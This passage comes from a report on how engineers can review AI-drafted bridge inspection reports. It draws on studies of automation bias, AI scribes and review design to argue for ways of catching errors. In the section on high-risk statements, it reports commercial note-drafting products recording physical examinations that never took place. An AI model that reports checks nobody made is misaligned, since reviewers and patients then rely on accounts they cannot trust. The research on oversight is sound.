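More experienced readers did much better, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The drop may overstate the harm compared with unaided reading, because correct suggestions could have raised the scores in the middle column. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but the 45.5% figure does not estimate how often experts catch errors at work.

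The effect was smaller in a study that used a real product. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's markings and once without. Half the scans had at least one false marking. When the three least experienced readers looked at the falsely marked spots without the AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm. With the AI, they were certain in seven. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the three moderately experienced readers, which could be chance, and stayed at 19 for the three most experienced.

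A reader who moves from "certainly no aneurysm" to "probably none" has become less sure but hasn't accepted the error, so these counts don't measure how often readers caught errors either. Each group had three readers, so one unusually careful neuroradiologist could account for much of the result. The study told readers to look at the AI's markings before the original images, which probably increased the markings' influence. Overall, the AI helped readers find more of the true aneurysms (97% with it and 88% without it).

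*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in a task closer to defect inspection, finding visual faults in video games. People were more accurate with a vision-language model's help, but their accuracy fell significantly when the model described an image wrongly. An agency could therefore get better reports on average while its reviewers do worse on the photographs that the model describes wrongly.

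### What physicians change in AI-written notes

Hospitals that use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft note, can also count the edits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports editing data for 960 notes at the University of California, Davis. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, though individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes untouched.

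Light editing may reflect a good draft rather than a careless reviewer. The physicians in that trial also assessed 356 drafts and had no concerns about 68% of them. They could only report errors they noticed, so the true share of clean drafts may be lower.

Clinicians correct facts as well as style in AI drafts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%, while only 7.2% swapped everyday wording for medical wording or the reverse. The study sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so its figures don't measure how many errors clinicians left uncorrected.

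Editing doesn't always make a note more accurate. In the Seoul study, assessors who didn't know which version they were reading rated the unedited drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness and the edited notes 4.38. The difference disappeared when Song and colleagues counted only the assessors' first look at each case, so it is weak evidence that editing did harm. The ratings also don't show that editing improved correctness much, perhaps because the drafts had few errors to remove.

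### Measured causes of missed errors

The usual explanation for these results is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The mammogram and aneurysm experiments measured it directly by comparing the same people's judgements under different suggestions. But Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. A junior engineer's draft might therefore mislead a reviewer as easily as an AI's.

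This points to anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see, whatever its source. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured a similar effect on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers made people more accurate when the model was right but did not significantly help them when it was wrong. On the questions the model got wrong, people who saw its output adopted the wrong answer more often than not. In Seoul, five of the six physicians edited AI drafts into notes that were closer in wording to the draft than to the notes they had written themselves on the same cases. This shows that the draft influenced their wording, although similar wording can be accurate.

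People also catch some types of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 members of the public to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them, including the errors. People caught 82% of altered figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the definitions they had been given.

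The bridge report contains close equivalents of these errors. Placing rust above Pier 1 instead of Pier 2 is like taking a figure from the wrong cell, since the reviewer only has to look up the right answer in the notes. Rating the superstructure 6 instead of 5 is like breaching the definitions. Engineers should be much better than the public at applying rating definitions, but the rating may still be harder to check than the pier. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research that also found more automation bias when the output was harder to verify.

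Beck and colleagues also tested the effect of effort. Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. The abstract mainly reports their greater tendency to accept errors, but their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison (68% against 66%) and no different in the fuller analysis. Attitudes had a clearer effect, as people who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors.

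But automation bias isn't universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In a bridge report, a sceptical reviewer could delete a correct statement that a bearing is rusted. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) found little over-reliance among people looking for faults with an AI's help, but the AI was often wrong, which may have kept them alert.

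### Proposed causes

Biro and colleagues suggest that attention falls when errors are rare, and that their physicians may have relaxed because most of the drafts were fine. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the number of faulty drafts, so they couldn't test it. Errors also weren't especially rare, since four of the 18 drafts contained them. Beck and colleagues first gave people either three correct figures or three wrong ones, and this made no difference to how they judged the rest. But a test with three figures over a few minutes can't show what happens after months of good drafts.

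If attention does fall when errors are rare, most of these experiments overstate how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary work. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and half of the scans in the aneurysm study had a false marking. In the invented bridge's draft, one statement in 30 is false.

Fluent prose may also lead reviewers to miss errors. A draft that calls a crack "consistent with fatigue at the weld toe" sounds as if someone examined the crack. Sánchez finds it plausible that confident language worsens automation bias but found no study that tested this directly. Such a study would have to put the same error into polished and clumsy versions of the same draft.

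Some direct evidence shows that people overlook what a machine leaves out, but it comes from images. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The group was small and the test set contained more AI errors than normal, but the size of the drop is worrying. Several radiologists in the aneurysm study said they weren't concerned about missed aneurysms because they assumed the makers designed the product to find nearly everything.

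There is less evidence on how often people catch omissions in written drafts. O'Kane and colleagues argue that omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. In Biro's simulation, only five of 20 physicians flagged the draft that failed to recognise the child's emergency, but they did little better on the other three errors. The Seoul audit found omissions in six drafts and checked whether the notes physicians wrote without the AI included the missing items. In 21 of 36 cases the notes didn't include them either, which suggests that many of the items were unimportant. The audit didn't report how often physicians restored missing items when editing, which an agency would need to know to estimate how often reviewers would catch the missing bearing.

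### What carries over to engineering

The table applies four of the measured catch rates to a bridge draft with four false statements.

| Study | Reviewers and errors | Catch rate | Errors left out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, in PcMED Project | 20 physicians, four faulty messages | 33% | 2.7 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez | Very experienced radiologists, 12 wrong suggestions | 45.5% | 2.2 |
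| Talkington and Molzahn | 30 engineering students, three errors | 56% | 1.8 |
| Song and colleagues | Six emergency physicians, one invention | 83% | 0.7 |

None of these numbers is a sound estimate for bridge engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The more general finding that qualified people miss a substantial share of errors in AI output probably applies to bridge engineers too, because they share the traits that might have kept physicians from missing errors but did not.

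*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies where experts did tasks like their real work, and that much of the strongest evidence came from online workers with no stake in the result. This is a good reason not to apply Beck's 31% to engineers. But the physicians in Biro's simulation were also experts doing a familiar task, and they missed two-thirds of the errors. Expertise also varies within a profession. The least experienced readers did worst in the mammogram, aneurysm and emergency department studies. Under the federal rules, a licensed engineer can lead a bridge inspection after six months of inspection experience.

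Physicians and engineers also work under time pressure and sign for the result, but a signature doesn't guarantee a careful check. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs. Responsibility can even make people more likely to follow the machine's answer. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up an AI finding they doubted. An engineer might likewise order a special inspection of girder 2's weld because deleting the reported crack from the draft feels riskier.

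The Seoul physicians typically finished a note in about half a minute, while reviewers usually spend far longer on a bridge report, which has 120 statements and 60 photographs. The evidence that more time helps is mixed. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy, though slower participants did catch more errors once the analysis allowed for other differences between people. Reviewers' attention is also more likely to lapse during a longer document.

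Site knowledge is probably a bigger advantage. The team leader has seen the bridge, just as the Seoul physicians had already worked through their cases. A quality control reviewer who knows the bridge only from the file is more like Biro's physicians. The two studies differed in too many other ways to prove that familiarity explains the gap between 33% and 83%. Memory is also selective. A team leader may remember that the bridge didn't have the cracked weld described in the draft, but not whether the gauge read three-eighths or five-sixteenths of an inch.

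Bridge reports also get a second check, which most of the medical experiments lacked. If a draft contains $E$ errors and the two reviewers, with catch rates $c_1$ and $c_2$, miss errors independently, the average number left, $R$, is

$$R = E(1-c_1)(1-c_2)$$

If the team leader catches 83% of errors and the quality control reviewer catches 33%, four errors would fall to about 0.4. If both catch only 33%, about 1.8 would remain. These estimates assume that the two reviewers miss errors independently, which is doubtful because both read the same draft and some errors are hard for everyone to catch. All 30 inspectors in the Purdue study missed the same 3¼-inch crack. In the worst case, the second reviewer finds nothing that the first one missed, so two reviewers who each catch 33% would leave 2.7 errors, the same as one reviewer.

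## Designing a review that catches errors

In most of the experiments above, people saw the AI's answer first and then decided for themselves how to check it. An agency can instead control what reviewers see, in what order, and what they must do before they sign. Researchers have tested several such changes, mainly on doctors, students and members of the public. No published experiment seems to have tested a full procedure on engineers who review AI-drafted inspection reports, so an agency has to extrapolate from these results.

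### How much the AI should do

*Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* describes a cautious division of work for inspecting concrete bridge decks in Japan. The AI only marks possible cracks on photographs. The inspector examines the deck up close, measures the cracks and assesses the deck's condition. The software estimates whether each pixel belongs to a crack, then removes short, isolated detections and keeps long, thin ones. On the test images, it rarely missed a continuous crack, and most of its false alarms were short segments.

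This division avoids some of the problems of a full draft, because a mark on a photograph contains no made-up thickness measurement and no persuasive prose. If the software runs during the inspection, the inspector can also check a mark by looking at the deck. A doubtful crack that first appears in a draft at the office may require a second trip to the bridge.

The framework's reasoning about attention is less convincing. The framework is meant to have inspectors check the places the AI has marked instead of searching the whole deck, which is safe only if the AI misses very little. In the British breast-screening experiment described earlier, readers found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used its prompts than when they worked without them. An inspector who checks only the marks could likewise overlook an unmarked crack. The results on test images can't show whether inspectors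 who use the marks find more cracks.

False alarms may also do more harm than the framework suggests. It treats them as fairly harmless because they only prompt a closer look. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers, making the final decision on mammograms from 220 women after seeing marks from either a commercial AI or another radiologist. The researchers had set the AI to find about as many cancers as the radiologists did, but it raised more false alarms, and the second readers removed only some of them. Their final accuracy was 80.8% after the AI and 85.0% after a radiologist. They rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. A stain that looks like a crack on a bridge deck may be as hard to dismiss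 as a benign mass.

If the AI drafts the full report, the inspector writes less but has to check for every kind of error at once. A reasonable compromise is to divide the work by the source of each statement. The AI turns the inspector's notes into prose, because a reviewer can quickly compare two short texts. It lists possible defects from the photographs separately, and only those the inspector accepts go into the report. The inspector takes the measurements and assigns the ratings. No experiment has compared this arrangement with a full draft. The AI could also offer its own rating, but only after the inspector has recorded one. Inspectors' ratings vary, and a second opinion might catch an unusual one.

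### Recording ratings before seeing the draft

This order is meant to prevent anchoring. An inspector who has already rated the superstructure a 5 can compare that rating with the draft's 6.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea online by asking 199 people to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

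| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Answered first, waited or clicked | 48% | 27% |
| Had no AI | – | 49% |

The three slower designs therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing wrong advice. They did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

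The slower designs did not improve overall accuracy (57%, against 56% for immediate advice). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People apparently rejected more good advice along with the bad. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for a bridge report, because a reviewer who doubts a correct statement can look it up, while an unquestioned error goes into the inventory. The agency should expect complaints about the slower designs. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

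Experts can still change a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing an AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice overturned an expert's earlier correct assessment. The experts had probably forgotten many of their first answers by the second round, so an inspector whose own rating is still on the screen may do better.

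A recorded rating also lets the agency measure how strongly the AI influences its inspectors. If $I$ is the inspector's first rating, $A$ the AI's and $F$ the final one, the weight of advice is

$$\omega = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

If the inspector records a 5, the AI suggests a 7 and the final rating is 6, $\omega$ is 0.5 because the inspector moved halfway to the AI's rating. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption, and $\omega$ is undefined if the first two ratings agree. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and another study in which general practitioners moved 54% of the way towards an AI's cancer risk estimate. A high value is worrying if inspectors move just as far when the AI is wrong, but it can also mean that they are following good advice.

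The main drawback of this order is usually time. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, several studies found that radiologists read scans faster when the AI's results were visible from the start, and performed only slightly worse. On a bridge the extra time should be small, since the inspector has to choose ratings anyway. A bigger limitation is that most of this research concerns single decisions. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) identifies this as a gap in adapting these designs to AI-written text. An inspector can record three ratings and a dozen measurements in advance, but not all 120 statements.

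### Showing the evidence beside each statement

The other statements need a check quick enough that people will do it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the ease of accepting it. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the correct exit from a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted. A wrong route visibly crossed a wall, so they could spot the error without solving the maze.

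Highlighting the route led people to accept a smaller share of wrong suggestions on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on a side. It made no difference on the small and medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted a benefit on the medium ones. Explanations that were easier to check also reduced over-reliance more. Many earlier studies may have found that explanations didn't help because reading an explanation often takes as much work as doing the task.

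For the invented bridge, the equivalent of the highlighted route is an image of the inspector's note, "web 3/8 in. at Pier 2", beside the sentence about the web. A paragraph explaining the model's reasoning or a link to a folder of 60 photographs would save the reviewer little work. When the sentence gives a location, the software should show a wide view as well as the close-up.

Evidence beside a statement can also make a false statement more convincing. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that link an AI's answer to supporting facts in the question. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading problems. The highlights made checking faster but made the students more inclined to believe wrong answers. A real photograph of girder 2 beside the false statement "cracked weld on girder 2" could have the same effect, especially if it shows a dark line that could be mistaken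 for a crack. For the few most serious statements, the software could show the photograph first and reveal the sentence only after the reviewer has described what is visible. This use of the answer-first design for text is untested.

Reviewers should also see any contradictions in the draft. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A second model that tidied the draft, for example by making a count match its list, would remove this warning. The software should flag the mismatch without changing the text.

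### Confirming high-risk statements one by one

A reviewer who reads 120 statements in a row may give the same attention to the street name as to the thickness of a corroded web. The software can instead stop at each statement that could affect safety until the reviewer responds.

The danger is that reviewers will tick boxes without properly checking the report. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others misread the evidence they had. A button labelled "Confirmed" would make it easy for a bridge reviewer to approve a report with similar confidence and miss its errors.

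It is better to ask reviewers for something they can get only from the evidence. The software could hide the number in the sentence about girder 4's web, ask the reviewer to type the thickness from the note, and then compare the two. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer figures when they had to correct each one they rejected, which made accepting easier. If reviewers have to type every value, accepting no longer saves effort. This approach is an inference from their result, and nobody seems to have tested it on inspection reports.

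The list of high-risk statements should include reassuring ones, such as "No cracks in girder 2", because AI systems sometimes report checks that nobody made. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which two of three commercial products that draft clinical notes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

False reassurance may also be harder to catch than a false alarm. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models computer code to check for security flaws, along with notes that were sometimes false. False notes that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, but false notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it. The study did not test people, but engineers might well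 behave similarly, since they have a reason to open the photograph when a draft reports a crack but may move on when it reports none.

A long checklist can also make a review worse. In a small pilot, Liu and Gao gave a model facts about the code, and it judged 11 of 30 pairs of programs correctly. When they presented the facts as a checklist, it got only five or six right, because it classified more programs as safe after working through the list. A human reviewer may also feel that the review is done once the list is complete. On the invented bridge, about 25 of the 120 statements might need individual confirmation, and the team leader should still read the rest.

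### Going from the field record to the draft

None of these steps helps a reviewer notice a rusted bearing that the draft leaves out. Fox and colleagues provide the best evidence on how to search for omissions, though they tested AI models, not people. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one intact note and one containing a single planted error, and had eight designs of AI judge score them. The judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where 50% is chance.

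Changing the procedure made the judges usefully better at finding omissions, but rewording the instructions did not. In the new procedure, the model first listed the facts in the consultation transcript, then checked whether each was in the note. The more sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. About a third of the improvement came from having a list of facts, and the rest from giving a separate verdict on each one. So software for bridge reviewers should probably ask for a yes or no on every defect, rather than just give them a list to keep in mind.

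People may gain less. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors, so the particular difficulty with omissions may be limited to models.

Both of the improved methods failed when a fact was missing from the section where it belonged but appeared elsewhere in the note. A bridge draft might recommend replacing a bearing but leave the bearing's defect out of the section on the bridge's condition. A reviewer who searched for "bearing" would find the word and tick the item off. Each item on the list should therefore name the section where the defect belongs.

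The inspector should write the list, because a model that overlooked the bearing while drafting could overlook it again while listing defects. The list also has to be selective. A good report leaves out many harmless details, and a reviewer who had to account for every mark in 60 photographs would soon start answering "yes" automatically. A list of fifteen defects that the inspector tagged at the bridge would be manageable. But it wouldn't include a defect the inspector never tagged, so someone still has to look through the photographs.

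### Marking uncertain text

Highlighting the sentences that the model is least sure about is one way to direct a reviewer's attention, but the evidence for it is discouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

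Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw scores for each step searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for those without scores, and opened fewer of the links provided. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The researchers suggest that the scores may have been overconfident and the questions too hard. The answers came from GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so better scores might help more today. The drop in checking is still a concern because a review depends on people opening the evidence.

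*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites earlier research in which highlighting uncertain words reduced over-reliance during information searches. It also warns that users have to understand that the highlighting measures uncertainty about words, not meaning. The highlighting may mark "rusted" because the model gave "corroded" a similar probability, but leave the wrong pier unmarked because the model gave it a high probability.

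*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring parts of a text, warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked. That assumption is risky because hallucinations that the model repeats every time usually go unmarked. It seems safer to mark facts about the evidence, such as "no note or photograph linked" or "measurement not recorded", which the reviewer can act on without knowing how the model calculates its confidence. Such labels could still make unlabelled sentences look checked.

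### A second person who starts from the evidence

A quality control reviewer who starts from the team leader's edited draft may miss the same errors the team leader missed. The reviewer could instead note the main defects and ratings from the field record before opening the draft.

Review by two readers has been used most in breast screening, where both readers check the same mammograms. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* cites an analysis of the English programme, which found that two readers, with a further decision when they disagreed, detected more cancers and recalled fewer women than one reader would have. The cancers that only the second reader found tended to be smaller and of lower grade. There has been little research on whether the second reader should see the first reader's decisions. European guidance used to recommend hiding them, but the latest version makes no recommendation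 except for research studies.

In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the second readers always saw the first reader's marks. The first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in 20 of them (38%). The study had no group that worked without the marks, so it can't show whether hiding them would have helped.

The study did test whether second readers should know that the marks came from an AI. Telling them raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from a radiologist. This is a good reason to label AI-written sentences, which takes almost no effort. But the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four second readers, and the experiment that Sánchez describes found little difference between advice attributed to an AI and advice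 attributed to a person.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a workflow in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. Cases that either radiologist finds suspicious, or that the AI rates among the highest risk, then go to a consensus meeting where the AI's results are available. An agency could likewise hide the AI's list of possible defects until two engineers have each formed their own view.

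Independent review takes longer and, because inspectors' ratings vary, produces many disagreements that aren't errors. On the invented bridge, the quality control reviewer should therefore work independently only on the three ratings and the most serious defects. A disagreement is a reason to call the team leader, who saw the bridge.

### Seeded errors

Research on visual search suggests that reviewers pay less attention when errors are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. At the lower rate, they look at fewer objects and decide sooner that no target is present.

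Real threats are too rare to give airport baggage screeners regular feedback on their performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that software at many airports inserts stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of real bags. This is a partial remedy, because screeners see threats more often and get regular feedback. Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor staff, so its widespread use doesn't prove that it helps screeners find real threats.

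In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) directly tested how adding known targets affects attention. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes, and 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with known targets, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the targets in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with eye tracking, 32 students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets with known targets added and 68.0% without them.

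The benefit did not carry over from one target to another. When students searched for both T and O but all the added displays contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Seeding a draft with spelling mistakes is therefore unlikely to help reviewers notice when a report names the wrong pier. The seeded errors should resemble the drafting system's own, including false reassurances and omitted defects.

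The number of seeded errors matters too. In the first experiment, the added displays raised the share with a target from 10% to as much as 25%. The invented bridge's draft has four false statements out of 120. If the software altered $s$ correct ones, the share of false statements would be

$$\frac{4 + s}{120}$$

Matching the 2.5-fold increase would require ten false statements in total, so $s$ would be 6. That is a lot of deliberate errors for a safety document. A smaller number may still help. In the second experiment, adding ten displays with a particular letter, for 200 displays in all, gave a small benefit at the edge of statistical significance. One or two seeded errors in some reports would be a cautious start, but their effect on engineers is unknown.

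A seeded error could remain in the final report, so the software should keep a clean copy, restore every altered statement before sign-off and block the report's release if any remain. It should never seed a draft that contains a possible critical finding, because someone might act on the draft before the errors are removed. Reviewers should know that the agency uses seeded errors, but not where they are. The agency can also use these errors to measure reviewers' catch rate.

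Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed to solve the problem of rare targets in earlier studies, including making people wait before they could answer, splitting the display in half, and using an eye tracker to show searchers where they hadn't looked. Software that makes reviewers scroll through every page, or greys out paragraphs until they have been open for ten seconds, may therefore achieve little. Having two people search produced mixed results.

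### Limiting the workload and making rejection easy

Time pressure seems to make wrong advice more harmful. When Rosbach and colleagues limited the time for each image, the experts relied more on the AI. Wrong advice did not overturn correct answers more often, but it moved the final answers further from the truth. This supports limiting how much each person reviews, but it doesn't show what the limits should be. An agency could start with hour-long sessions and two AI-drafted reports per reviewer per day, then adjust these numbers using its own results. These limits could create a backlog, which would bring the time pressure back.

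Paying reviewers for accuracy is an unreliable alternative. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that larger rewards for correct answers reduced over-reliance in the maze task. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants and found no meaningful improvement, though the bonus was only £0.75. An agency should at least avoid incentives that work against accuracy, such as a daily target for approved drafts.

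A reviewer also needs a practical way to act on doubts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Reviewers should be able to reject a statement in a draft report with one click, without first writing a replacement. The result from Beck and colleagues suggests that they will then reject more false statements but also more correct ones. Rejected statements should therefore go to a list of queries for the team leader rather than disappear.

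Rejecting a whole draft is harder because the reviewer then has to write the report from the notes. The agency should allow time for that, keep the old report template usable, and not count rejections against the reviewer. No experiment covered here tested the effect of penalties, but a reviewer who expects blame or an evening of unpaid work has a reason to accept a poor draft.

### The procedure on the invented bridge

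The table combines these choices. "Tested" means at least one experiment in another field supports the main idea. None of the steps has direct evidence from reviewers of AI-drafted bridge reports.

| Step | Who sees what | What they must do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | The team leader sees the bridge, with no AI output | Enter ratings of 6, 5 and 6, the measurements and a list of defects, then lock them | Tested: answering first reduced over-reliance, but not below the level of harm |
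| 2. Check possible defects | The team leader sees the AI's marks on the photographs, still at the bridge | Accept or reject each mark after looking at the spot | Judgement |
| 3. Search for omissions | The team leader sees the defect list beside the draft | Answer yes or no for each defect in its proper section | Tested on AI models only |
| 4. Confirm high-risk statements | The team leader sees one statement at a time, with its note or photograph | Type the value or location from the evidence | Judgement, though tests support evidence that is easy to check |
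| 5. Read the rest | The team leader sees the full draft, with AI-written text labelled | Edit, accept or reject with one click | Tested: labels led to more corrections in breast screening |
| 6. Review independently | The quality control reviewer sees the notes and photographs, without the ratings or the draft | Rate the three components and list serious defects, then compare | Judgement, though tests support a second reader |
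| 7. Find seeded errors | Both reviewers see one or two altered statements in some drafts | Correct them during steps 3 to 6, before the software restores the clean text | Tested on students searching for letters |
| 8. Limit and reject | Both reviewers see their workload and a button that rejects the draft | Stop after an hour, and reject a poor draft without penalty | Judgement |

The 25 high-risk statements would include the three ratings, the remaining thickness of girder 4's web, the location of each serious defect, every report of a crack, and every claim that a main member has no cracks. They would also include comparisons with the last inspection and recommendations for major repairs. The team leader would confirm "above Pier 2" from the note and find the missing bearing in step 3, because that bearing is on the locked list.

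The false crack in girder 2 shows why the order matters. If the AI's mark appears in step 2, the team leader can look at the weld and reject the mark within a minute. If the crack first appears in the draft, the team leader has to rely on notes and memory. The team leader can delete the statement if a note says that someone examined that weld up close and found no crack, although such examinations sometimes miss cracks. If nobody examined it and the photograph shows a dark line, neither reviewer can settle it at a desk, so someone has to return to the bridge.

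The reviewer should also ask for a return visit when a measurement needed for a strength calculation is missing or contradictory, such as a web thickness of 3/8 inch in one note and 5/16 inch in another, or when a main member has no usable photographs and no notes. If ratings differ, the reviewer should phone first, then ask for a return visit if the call doesn't resolve the difference and the choice of rating would move the bridge from fair to poor or change its inspection interval. A draft that puts a pier in the wrong place or repeats an old sentence about a watertight joint needs no visit if this year's notes give the answer.

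The team leader should report a possible critical finding while still at the bridge, without waiting for any of these steps. A reviewer who discovers one later should call the agency immediately so that it can restrict traffic while someone checks. After any return visit, the team leader should add the new evidence to the field record before anyone changes the draft, so that the quality control reviewer can trace the corrected sentence to a measurement or photograph.

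## The cost and time of review

An AI draft saves money only if checking and correcting it takes less time than writing the report without AI. The cost of running the AI hardly matters, because people's time costs far more. It is harder to decide how much checking to pay for, which depends on how many errors the checking removes and how much harm they would do.

### Machine time and model prices

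On a consumer graphics card, Yasuno's model took 10.06 seconds per photograph to describe the damage, down from 33.79 seconds before optimisation. At that speed, the invented bridge's 60 photographs would take about ten minutes. The fixed rules that filter out bad descriptions add about a hundredth of a second each.

BridgeGuard, which checks coded ratings and does not draft reports, takes 18.27 seconds per bridge, so it could check Delaware's 874 bridges in under four and a half hours. Darji and Darji compare this with hours of manual work, but they measure the system in seconds per bridge and the manual work in estimated hours per review cycle, so the comparison doesn't show how much time the system saves. Their language model writes 25.7 tokens (pieces of words) per second on local hardware. At that speed, a draft of 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, would take less than three minutes.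 Describing the photographs, writing the draft and running the checks might therefore take a quarter of an hour, and the computer could do this while the team drives back.

Commercial models usually charge by the token, with separate prices for what the model reads and what it writes:

$$C_{\text{model}} = \frac{T_{\text{in}}P_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}P_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $P$ is the price per million. Suppose each photograph uses 1,500 tokens, the notes and manuals add 30,000, and the model writes 10,000, including its reasoning. At illustrative prices of \$5 per million tokens read and \$25 per million written, one draft costs 85 cents. Ten passes, used to generate repeated drafts and have a second model judge them, would cost \$8.50. Prices vary widely between models and change often, so an agency should use its supplier's current figures.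 Even at ten times these prices, ten passes would cost less than an hour of an engineer's time.

### What an inspection and its report cost

The best measurements of inspectors' time come from Delaware. For *Lean Construction Applications for Bridge Inspection* (Masoud, Clarke-Sather and McConnell, 2017), a researcher followed three team leaders through 26 routine inspections and timed each activity with a stopwatch. The inspections took 14 working days, with about 465 minutes recorded per day, or about 250 minutes of the team leader's time per bridge. Report writing took a third of that, or 83 minutes.

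The team leaders also finished some reports at home or on later days. When the extra time they reported is included, writing rises to half of the total. If the other work stayed at 167 minutes per bridge, writing also took about 167 minutes. This higher figure relies partly on the team leaders' own accounts, but the lower one leaves out the writing done later.

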